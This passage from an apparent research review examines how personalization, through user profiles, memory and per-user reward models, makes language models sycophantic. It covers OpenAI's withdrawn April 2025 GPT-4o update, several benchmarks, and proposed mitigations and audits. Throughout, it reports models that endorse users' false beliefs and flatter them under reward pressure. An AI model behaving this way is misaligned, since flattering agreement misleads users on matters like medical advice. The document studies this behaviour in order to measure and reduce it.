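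For each value, the researchers wrote a second set of criteria that emphasized its opposite, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on each set. The training method has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that the judge scores above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each version on messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from an assistant.

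| Criteria used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizing the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasizing its opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the first and last rows was 2.95 points. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further.

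The effect is modest, especially next to the 38% of cases in which the neutral version already agreed inappropriately. It is also smaller than the 7-point rise the same researchers measured when they put a matching user profile before the question. The effect depends on which values are selected. For 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing the value raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The researchers trained only one small model with one method, so the result shows that well-meant criteria can reward agreement, but not how often they do so in commercial training.

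### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, its changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

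Changing the relative weights of reward signals can push an assistant towards agreement even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary reward favours a correction over an endorsement by 2 points, and user ratings favour the endorsement by 1. With equal weights, the correction leads by 1. If the developer triples the weight on ratings, the endorsement leads by 1, and training moves the assistant towards it. A personal reward added to a shared one would work the same way.

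Memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the launch. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. Users tend to like a flattering model, so their approval was poor evidence for launching it.

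The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalization, including a choice of default personalities, arguing that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. When a user picks a personality from a menu, nobody has to infer her taste from her choices between answers, which avoids the confounding in a learned reward. But if she picks a warm one, the results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model may still make more mistakes.

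## Measured effects of personalization on factual accuracy

To test directly whether learning a user's taste in style leads to flattery, researchers would fit a reward model to one person's taste, then count how often the resulting assistant endorses that person's mistakes. Existing experiments each do part of this. Dong and colleagues fitted reward models to individual users and measured how the models' general judgment changed. Other researchers skipped the reward model, gave trained assistants a description of the user, and checked whether the assistants became more agreeable.

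### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on PersonalLLM, Reddit TL;DR and P-SOUPS, mostly using Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. One method, group preference optimization (GPO), trains a small network to predict a user's choices from numerical representations of a few of their other choices. The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly with all the training data.

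| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User embeddings, as in Personalized RLHF | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Single reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User ID in front of the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Existing reward model, not trained on these users | 62% | 65% | 51% |
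| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

User embeddings were the most accurate on all three datasets, but they needed a lot of data. With only 1,000 training pairs from P-SOUPS, they predicted 55% of choices correctly, while separate reward models predicted 74%. Embeddings were also less accurate than a separate model for the minority user in PersonalLLM (57% versus 71%). GPO worked best for new users, reaching 83% accuracy from 30 pairs each, close to the 85% that separate models reached with the full data.

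### The personalization tax

Training a reward model to better predict one person's choices may make it worse at other tasks, a loss Dong and colleagues call the personalization tax. To measure it, they started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained a separate copy on each user's preference pairs. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better. For comparison, they also trained a single copy on everyone's pairs.

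| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| TL;DR, one user at a time | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, all users together | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| PersonalLLM, one user at a time | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM, all users together | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS, one user at a time | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, all users together | 70% | 58% | 65% |

The paper's headline figure is a fall of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. In the detailed results, the reward models trained on one user's preference pairs lost up to 20 points on chat, but at most 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning, with the safety and reasoning losses both on P-SOUPS.

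The reward model trained on all users' pairs lost more accuracy than the personalized ones on every test, so much of the loss may come from further training on these datasets rather than from fitting one person. But P-SOUPS users disagree with one another on nearly every pair, so a model trained on all of them receives close to random labels, which could erase earlier abilities. A better control would be a model trained on the same number of pairs, with labels most people would agree on.

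Training reward models on individual TL;DR judges did not lower their accuracy on RewardBench, but it did not help them predict the judges' choices either. They predicted 65% of choices both before and after training, so they had probably learned little about anyone's taste. On PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, training improved prediction by 15 points each, yet the loss of accuracy on RewardBench was much larger for P-SOUPS. The loss therefore seems to depend more on what a model learns about a user than on how much it learns. Some P-SOUPS users prefer less informative answers, and a model trained on such a user's choices could easily prefer the worse answer in a RewardBench pair. The PersonalLLM users are themselves existing reward models, which probably already favour most of what RewardBench counts as good.

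These results show that fitting a reward model to a user can make it worse at judgments unrelated to that user's taste. They don't show whether the model becomes more willing to accept the user's mistakes, because RewardBench doesn't include users with beliefs. The size of the loss may differ in current models, which are much stronger than Llama-2-7B.

### Profiles that match the question

Assistants can also learn about a user from the prompt, for example when a memory feature adds details from past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects inappropriate agreement, using the same automatic grader as in their study of preference data.

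The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from an assistant talking to that person. The messages make claims about facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's own work, and the nature of AI. The researchers labelled each claim in advance as invalid, contested or unverifiable. They then sent the messages to 14 models, either alone or preceded by various kinds of context.

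| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person it was written for | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
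| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

The matched profile makes models more agreeable because it contains information connected to the claim. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the effect, because the technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The profile format doesn't explain it either, because someone else's profile had little effect. The matched profile's effect shrinks when 32,000 tokens of conversation separate it from the message, perhaps because the model attends less to the profile or because a personal conversation already contains much of the same information.

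All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given the matched profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. Without any context, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. An average over these models therefore poorly predicts how any one assistant will behave.

The tone of the message had a larger effect than the profile. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The profile's average effect was about the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) and medium-stakes claims (6.94 points).

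No claim in the test was labelled valid, so the experiment can't show whether profiles also make models more likely to accept users' correct claims. The profiles also mix many kinds of personal information, so the results don't show whether a taste for gentle answers alone would have raised agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and don't claim that it estimates how often the problem occurs among real users.

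### Real conversation histories

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask a language model. Each student sent 90 queries on average, in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models as context and asked the models for personal advice.

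The ten advice scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. In all ten, readers had blamed the person who posted. Each scenario ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" GPT-4o judged an answer sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

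The researchers supplied either the full conversation or a memory profile, which is a summary of the user that a model extracted from the conversation. The increases in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With the full conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
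| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short summary of the user raised agreement with the user far more than the conversation it came from did. The summary contains no more information than the conversation, but Jain and colleagues presented it with an instruction to personalize the answer. They suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user, since a model may reasonably interpret it as a request to agree with the user.

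Personal information wasn't always necessary to raise agreement either. Random conversations from a public dataset raised it by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a slight fall with technical conversations. The figures for Llama are less reliable, because it often produced nonsense when given long contexts and the researchers had to exclude many of its runs.

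GPT 5.1 is evidence that an assistant can receive a user's history without becoming more agreeable. Even without any context, though, it found no fault with the user in 41% of its answers, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

The students also read two explanations from the models on each of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes. One was written with the student's conversation as context and the other without it. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Context alone made no significant difference, but explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model had guessed those views more accurately. For each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale, the match rating rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points for GPT 4.1 Mini.

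Neither task directly measures factual accuracy. A forum's verdict on a quarrel is a widely shared moral judgment, and a policy explanation can favour one side without containing a false statement.

### PRISK

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Its evaluation, PRISK, compares the answers of 13 models in four conditions: no information about the user, a profile, memories retrieved from past conversations, and both. The profile lists ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The past conversations are synthetic.

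The paper's abstract reports an average degradation of 61.7% in sycophantic bias. This figure is a drop in points on a 100-point scale, not an increase in the share of sycophantic answers. A language model compared each answer with a general answer and scored it from 1 to 5 on how far it had moved towards the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 100 means no movement. The 13 models averaged 86.9 without user information and 25.3 with both a profile and memories, a difference of 61.7 before rounding. On the judge's original scale, this is a fall from about 4.5 to 2.0.

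A fall of this size means the assistants' answers changed a lot, but it doesn't show how many contained an error. Two answers that both move towards the user's preference can get the same score even if one misstates a fact and the other only gives more space to the option she likes. Wang and colleagues stress that such changes aren't always harmful.

On posts from the same Reddit forum where readers had blamed the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly sided with the user 67.5% of the time even without a profile. Adding a profile raised this rate by 19.5%, apparently in percentage points.

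The profile was the main cause of the change. In a statistical analysis of the four conditions, a profile alone lowered the judge's score by 2.08 points on the five-point scale, and memories alone lowered it by 0.56. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side, so the models were evidently responding to what the profile said the user wanted.

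PRISK also measured accuracy on established tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, with the questions reworded as if a user were asking them. A profile lowered accuracy on these tests by at most 4.3%. This is PRISK's most direct evidence about factual accuracy, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the sycophancy score does.

Profiles also affected what the answers left out. For questions with many possible suggestions, Wang and colleagues had a language model list the options that would be useful to each person, then measured what share of them appeared in the answer. The average fell from 81% without user information to 40% with a profile and memories. Personalization is meant to narrow answers somewhat, but the omitted options were ones the language model had judged useful to that user, and they varied with attributes such as age and gender.

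In other cases, personalization did not change the facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product correctly to a retired police officer, then compared it to the way crime statistics measure a city's safety. PRISK counts this comparison as irrelevant personalization, which may be tiresome.

Hu and colleagues' OP-Bench (2026) tests for a related problem, assistants that overuse their memories, using dialogues from the earlier LoCoMo dataset. According to Wang and colleagues, it covers several ways assistants personalize too much but, unlike PRISK, doesn't trace them to the profile or the memories.

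### Knowledge questions with a wrong answer attached

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) provides the clearest contrary evidence. It tested nine models on 499 philosophy and 500 law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The user's message ended with a statement that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. Half of the runs also included a short description of an invented person, with randomly chosen age, education, income and personality traits.

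The user's wrong belief alone lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding the description of the user increased the losses by about one point, to 15 and 16.

Eight of the nine models in philosophy and seven of the nine in law showed no significant change in how often they chose the user's wrong answer. The only significant change in law that Kelley and Riedl name is a decrease for Mistral Small 3.2 24B, which adopted the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time without the description and 57.2% with it.

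A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 500 questions per subject, comparing two rates for one model can reliably detect only differences of roughly six points or more, about the size of the average rise in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. But the average losses in accuracy across all nine models are also nearly identical, so a large general effect on these questions is unlikely.

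The same descriptions did change the tone of the models' answers. Kelley and Riedl gave GPT-4o mini two answers to a personal question, one written with a description of the user and one without, and asked which was more emotionally validating. The personalized answer won 65.8% of comparisons on general advice questions and 63.8% on posts from the Reddit forum, compared with the 50% expected if the description made no difference. It was also judged more tentative in about 70% and 68% of comparisons, respectively.

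The warmer tone didn't make the advice more compliant. On general advice questions, the personalized answer accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8% of comparisons, so the models usually challenged that view more when they had information about the user. On the Reddit posts, personalization didn't change how much blame the models assigned to the user. A developer would want a personalized style to work this way, with a gentler manner and no loss of judgment.

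Debates gave a less reassuring result. After a user said only that they strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's position, a judge rated the personalized answer more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons. Most of this difference could be stylistic, because the judge counted hedging words, questions and invitations to discuss as openness. When Kelley and Riedl had two copies of a model argue for ten rounds, the defending copy didn't abandon its position significantly more often when it was given a description of its opponent. It did so more often only when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, for example by describing what the issue meant to its family. That condition changed the argument as well as the information about the user.

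### Why the results disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they ask different things of the assistant.

| Test | Task | Information about the user | Source of the user's view | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycoDrift (Bhattacharjee's messages) | Answer a message written to draw agreement | Invented profile that fits the message | The message | Share of answers that agree inappropriately |
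| Students' histories | Judge the user's conduct in a conflict | Real conversations or a summary of them | Implied by the question | Share of answers that suggest no fault |
| PRISK | Judge conflicts and answer questions neutrally | Ten attributes, including a preference | The post or the profile | Judge's score for movement towards the user |
| MMLU-Pro | Choose one of several fixed answers | Random personality and background | The message | Share of answers that match the user's wrong choice |

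The most important difference is probably whether the profile is relevant to the question. A random person's age and temperament don't indicate which answer to a law question would please them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, someone else's profile also had little effect, although the messages were designed to invite agreement. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that a profile does harm mainly when it contains information connected to the claim.

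Where the assistant learns the user's view matters for a similar reason. On MMLU-Pro, the message already names the answer the user wants to hear, so a profile adds no information about it. In PRISK, the profile often reveals the preference, and reversing the preference reverses the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the messages in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study also state the user's claim, and a matched profile still raised agreement. A profile can also give the assistant reasons to sympathise with the user.

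The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for agreeing with the user. The MMLU-Pro prompt allowed only a single letter as an answer, so the assistant couldn't soften its answer, omit a qualification or praise the user first. It can do all three when answering an advice question, where reasonable people may also disagree about how much blame the user deserves. The lack of an effect on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant would soften a correction in prose.

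Finally, the effect sizes are on different scales. Seven points in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment means that seven more answers in every hundred agreed inappropriately. The 62 points in PRISK measure how far the average answer moved. Wang and colleagues rate Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.2 out of 100 when it has a profile, one of the lowest scores among their models, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues say some Claude models almost never agree inappropriately. An answer can apparently lean strongly towards a user's preferences without endorsing a claim that needed correction.

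Together, these experiments make it likely that information about a user can make a model agree with that user more on questions of judgment, at least when the information is relevant. The evidence that it lowers accuracy on questions with a definite answer is much weaker. No experiment has yet combined a relevant user profile, questions with checkable answers and free-form replies while reporting factual errors separately from other kinds of agreement.

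### The missing experiment

A larger limitation is that these experiments, apart from Dong and colleagues' work, change what the assistant reads about the user. None of them trains an assistant, or chooses among its drafts, with a reward learned from that user's style choices. A profile that mentions a user's opinions could make an assistant agreeable even if a reward model fitted to the user's taste in length and tone would not. A reward model could also make an assistant agreeable when a profile would not, because a profile in a prompt involves no selection among drafts.

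To close this gap, researchers could ask a few hundred people to each judge about 50 pairs of answers that make the same claims but differ in tone, length or format. Each person would also judge 50 ordinary pairs, in which style and content vary together, as they do in PRISM. The researchers would then fit two personalized reward models for each person, one to each set of choices, and repeat this with several model designs, such as a user latent, weighted features and a written profile.

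The next step would test the reward models on questions with verified answers, about subjects such as medicine and history. Every question would appear in three versions, in which the user states no opinion, a correct belief or a false one. For each version, the researchers would write four answers, a true one and a false one in the user's preferred style and the same two in another style. The quantity to measure is the truth gap:

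truth gap = r(x, true answer, u) − r(x, false answer, u)

with both answers in the same style. If the gap shrinks after the reward model learns from a person's choices, those choices have changed how it scores facts. Suppose the reward model scores a true answer about antibiotics 3 points above a false one for a user with no history. If the gap for the woman with a cold is 1, the predicted chance that the model favours the truth falls from 95% to 73%, even though she has only ever chosen between styles.

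The researchers would also have to check finished answers, since accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to them. An assistant would draft 16 answers to each question, and each reward model would pick from the first draft alone, the first four and all 16. People who don't know which model made the choice would count false statements, endorsements of the user's mistake, missing qualifications and corrections of users who were right. The participants would rate how well they liked the style, because a reward model could pass every accuracy test without having learned anything about the user. A smaller version of the experiment would also train an assistant to maximize the rewards.

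The combination of results would point to the cause. If the reward fitted to ordinary pairs shrinks the truth gap but the one fitted to same-claim pairs doesn't, the problem lies in histories that mix style with agreement. If both shrink it, the reward model is generalizing from style to substance. If neither does, but false answers become more common as the number of drafts grows, the assistant's drafts in the preferred style are less accurate to begin with, as the warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues would suggest.

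The experiment would need about 1,800 answers in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in false endorsements from 10% to 13%, and more if errors in answers to the same person are correlated. With 300 participants, that means at least six questions per person in each condition. Checking the answers would be the main expense.

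## Methods for keeping style preferences out of factual judgments

If a user's style choices shrink the truth gap, a developer can change the choices the reward model learns from, the features a user can weight, how a personal score is combined with a shared one, the shared score itself, or what the assistant reads about the user. Researchers have tried few of these methods on personalized reward models, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary reward models and assistants. The methods assume that style and content are at least partly separable, and the evidence for that is mixed.

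### Learning taste from reworded answers

The most direct method is to train the personal part of the reward only on pairs of answers that make the same claims in different words. That part would then never be trained on a user's choice between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them. The developer would ignore choices between answers that make different claims, or use them only to train the score that all users share.

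Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) show one way to make pairs of answers meant to differ only in style. For *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether reward models notice small errors, they had GPT-4o write a detailed answer with headings and lists, remove the formatting without altering the content, and then summarize the result. Removing the formatting is fairly safe, but summarizing isn't. On general chat questions, the detailed plain versions of the correct answers average 351 tokens and the summaries 40, so a summary must leave out most of the claims. A user who picks the summary may like short answers, or may not want to hear what it omits. A developer could shorten the answers less, or accept pairs that share a verdict and every warning but not every detail.

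Even perfectly matched pairs don't guarantee that a style preference stays separate from factual judgments, because a reward model may represent warmth and agreement in overlapping ways. Suppose that making an answer warmer moves its representation by (1, 0), and making it agree with the user moves it by (0.6, 0.8). If a user has chosen only between reworded answers, and her choices give her the weights (2, 0), an answer that agrees with her gains 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. The reward model then predicts that she will choose a warm endorsement over a warm correction 77% of the time, although her choices contain no evidence that she prefers agreement.

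### Letting users weight only named style features

A developer can also restrict what the personal part of the reward measures. The score becomes

r(x, y, u) = s(x, y) + w₁(u) f₁(y) + … + w_k(u) f_k(y)

where s is a score that all users share and the f's are style features such as the number of words or headings. A program can count words without reading the claims. Two answers of the same length and layout, one true and one false, therefore get the same personal score whatever the user's weights.

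The 13 properties behind the simulated users in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* could be measured by counting. But many tastes people care about, such as warmth, can't be measured this way and need a trained classifier. A classifier trained on human writing may treat agreement as a sign of warmth. If the developer adds the hand-made factuality feature the paper suggests, it should go in the shared score, where no user's choices could lower its weight.

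Limiting a user's personal weights to style keeps them from favoring a false answer only when the answers have the same style, and an assistant's drafts usually differ in both style and content. Suppose the assistant writes a long correct answer with a shared score of 2.0 and a short false one with a shared score of 0.5. The user likes short answers, so her personal scores are 0.2 for the correct answer and 2.0 for the false one. When the shared and personal scores are added, the false answer wins by 2.5 to 2.2, although her weights apply only to length.

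### Capping the personal term

The developer can prevent this by limiting the personal score to a range from −B to B. With B = 0.7, the false answer's personal score falls from 2.0 to 0.7, and the correct answer wins 2.2 to 1.2. The correct answer also wins for every other user, because the personal scores of two answers can differ by at most 2B, or 1.4 here, and so can't reverse a shared gap of more than 1.4. Even if the correct answer gets −0.7 and the false one gets 0.7, the correct answer wins 1.3 to 1.2.

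Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to both of the woman's personal scores wouldn't change her taste. But the cap would then cut both scores to 0.7, and her preference would disappear. The developer should therefore subtract the average personal score of all the drafts for a prompt before applying the cap. A smooth cap, such as B × tanh(score/B), also keeps the order of two drafts that both exceed the limit, while a hard cap would leave them tied.

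The cap weakens strong tastes. For someone who picks short answers nine times in ten, the scores of short and long answers should differ by 2.2, but a cap of 0.7 allows a difference of at most 1.4, which corresponds to picking short answers 80% of the time. This matters little for best-of-n if the drafts are equally correct, because only their order counts. Training needs a wider margin between true and false answers than best-of-n does. With β = 1 and the true answer ahead by 0.1, the worst case, an assistant that started out equally likely to write either answer would still write the false one 48% of the time after training.

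A bigger problem is that the guarantee depends on the shared score. Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A public reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer false version. To protect the correct sentence's lead of 0.01, B would have to be below 0.005, which leaves almost no room for taste. No cap would help against the longer false sentence, because the shared score already ranks it first.

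A developer could choose the cap, B, by measuring the shared-score gaps on questions with known answers, then setting B to half the gap that, say, 95% of them exceed. If that cap is too small to reflect users' tastes, the shared score needs to be improved before anyone personalizes it. Unlike the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, a cap doesn't require the developer to detect which answers endorse a false belief. But it can't reduce a bias towards agreement already in the shared score.

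### Scoring correctness and pressure separately

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, try to improve the shared score by splitting it into parts. They argue that a single score mixes two failures, giving in to a user's pressure and ignoring the evidence. Their training data contain 800 groups of examples on mathematics, physics, and matters of opinion such as politics. Each group has a question, an opinion, and two passages of evidence, one supporting the opinion and one contradicting it. A simulated user asserts the opinion with increasing authority, from a student to a Nobel laureate.

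The reference for each reply is the answer that the model gave to the same question and evidence when nobody was pressing it. A second model estimates the probability E that the reply follows from this reference answer, and the probability C that it contradicts it. The reward is

a × correctness + b × context fidelity + c × pressure resistance + d × position − e × agreement

where a to e are fixed weights and the terms are as follows.

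| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Correctness | E |
| Context fidelity | E |
| Pressure resistance | 1 − C |
| Position | E − C if the evidence contradicts the user, otherwise 0 |
| Agreement | 1 if the reply hedges, plus the probability that it supports the user's opinion |

On matters of opinion, the correctness term drops out and its weight moves to pressure resistance.

For example, a user says she is a nurse and is certain that antibiotics will clear up a cold, which the evidence contradicts. Suppose a correction has E = 0.9, C = 0.02 and a 1% probability of supporting her opinion, while an endorsement has E = 0.02, C = 0.95 and a 95% probability of supporting it. If every weight is 1, the correction scores about 3.7 and the endorsement about −1.8. None of these terms measures warmth, so a kind correction and a curt one should get similar scores, and a capped personal term can then determine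 which one ranks higher.

Mohsin and colleagues trained several small models with this reward, then tested five of them on SycophancyEval, whose prompts apply pressure in ways the training did not. The table shows how often each model gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer and when the user replied "Are you sure?" to the model's answer.

| Model | Wrong answer suggested: before | After | "Are you sure?": before | After |
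|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 61.2% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% | 64.1% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 53.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% | 58.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The first set of improvements is large and consistent, but the trained models still gave in more than half the time. These rates are easier to interpret than the paper's own metrics. Its main text treats a high context-faithfulness score as a sign that a model follows the evidence, but an appendix treats it as a sign that the model ignores the evidence.

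The training helped less with the kinds of pressure that a user who likes warm answers might apply. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, the trained model validated users less and answered more directly, with gains of 11 to 18 points, but it was no better at challenging a user's framing or moral judgment. In another test, which hid the pressure in the story the user told, the trained model resisted appeals to authority and consensus better than the original, but on matters of opinion it did slightly worse when the user was emotionally invested in the answer.

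The reward's design also has weaknesses. Because the reference is the model's own answer, a model that is wrong without pressure learns to stay wrong under pressure. Correctness and context fidelity have the same formula, so on factual questions they act as a single term with a larger weight. As written, the agreement term also applies when the evidence supports the user, so it penalizes a reply for agreeing with a user who is right. Early versions of the training drifted towards very short, evasive replies, so the researchers gave no reward to any reply under 60 words, a rule that would have to be removed for a user who likes two-line answers.

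### Deciding when to use memory

An assistant that never reads a user's profile can't lean towards the opinions in it, but it also misses facts that change the correct answer, such as a penicillin allergy when the user asks for medical advice. Developers therefore need a rule for when the assistant should use the profile.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies when people want answers that use memories about them. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and had them build memory profiles from their ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. For each of a participant's past questions, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine relevant memories and one without, and the participant compared the two answers. The researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people. They also varied how strongly they prompted the model to use the memories.

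| Instruction about memory | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more the prompt pushed the model to use memories, the less people liked its answers. The researchers had picked the questions where memory changed the answer most, so the figures don't show how often memory helps in ordinary use.

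Automatic judges chose answers that drew on personal information more often than participants did. On the 291 pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a public reward model chose it 81% of the time. An assistant trained on either judge's scores would probably bring up personal details more than users want.

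The researchers then trained a small model to predict the participants' choices from 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether the answer relies on assumptions about the user that go beyond what she said in her question. For people who weren't in its training data, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. Always choosing the answer without memory would be correct 55% of the time, and a language model applying the same kind of criteria was correct 59.6% of the time. Participants who repeated a comparison three days later picked the same side 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong, so a better model may not be able to improve much on 72.8%.

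A developer could use this model as a gate by writing both answers and sending the one it scores higher, although the researchers haven't yet tested this in training or in use. The gate has two weaknesses as a protection for facts. The model learns what people like, so someone who enjoys answers that play to her distrust of drug companies would teach it to allow them. It also favours memories that are relevant to the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile raised inappropriate agreement mainly when it was connected to the user's claim, so a gate based on relevance could admit the memories that do harm.

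Sorting memories by kind would be safer. On a question with a checkable answer, the assistant would read the user's circumstances, such as an allergy or a prescription, and her preferences about style, but not her opinions. Some memories would be hard to sort. For example, "Stopped taking statins because they made her ill" is part medical history and part belief about a drug.

### Swapping the user's stated belief

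Developers also need to check whether these methods work. In one audit, they ask the assistant a question with a known answer and vary only the user's stated belief, which is true, false or absent. The user's reward model stays fixed, so the facts in the answer shouldn't change between versions.

Mohsin and colleagues define a similar standard, pressure independence, under which a model must give the same distribution of answers with and without pressure. That is too strict for a personalized assistant, which may reasonably begin with "You're right" in one version and explain a misconception in another. The audit should therefore compare claims rather than wording. A judge would list each answer's verdict, main claims and warnings, and count the differences. The developer should also send each version twice, because answers vary by chance and only differences beyond that variation indicate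 a problem.

To isolate the effect of personalization, the developer can compare the result with that of a user who has no history:

spillover = (A_right − A_wrong) for this user − (A_right − A_wrong) with no history

where A_right and A_wrong are the shares of correct answers when the user's stated belief is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the woman gets correct answers 95% of the time when she is right and 80% when she is wrong, while the figures without a history are 94% and 88%. The assistant already leans towards users by 6 points, and her reward adds another 9.

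Wang, Wu and colleagues ran a related test in PRISK by reversing the preferences in users' profiles. Most of their questions had no single correct answer, so a change of side wasn't necessarily an error.

Some of what a user says should change the answer. Mohsin and colleagues distinguish evidence, such as a user's explanation of how a drug behaves in the body, from pressure, such as a user saying that as a doctor she expects agreement. If the woman says that a test found a bacterial infection, antibiotics may well be right for her. The audit must therefore swap only beliefs that don't affect which answer is correct.

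A swap test also misses errors that don't depend on the user's belief. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more mistakes even when the user stated no opinion. An assistant that told everyone antibiotics cure colds would pass a swap test, so the developer also needs to check answers against known correct ones.

### How far style separates from content

Some reward models already give separate scores for correctness and style, which should make personalization easier. Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench to test one of them, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which Nvidia trained to rate correctness and verbosity separately. Each RM-Bench question has a right answer and a wrong answer, both in short and long versions. If the scores measured what their names suggest, right answers would score higher on correctness at any length, and long answers would score higher on verbosity whether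 right or wrong.

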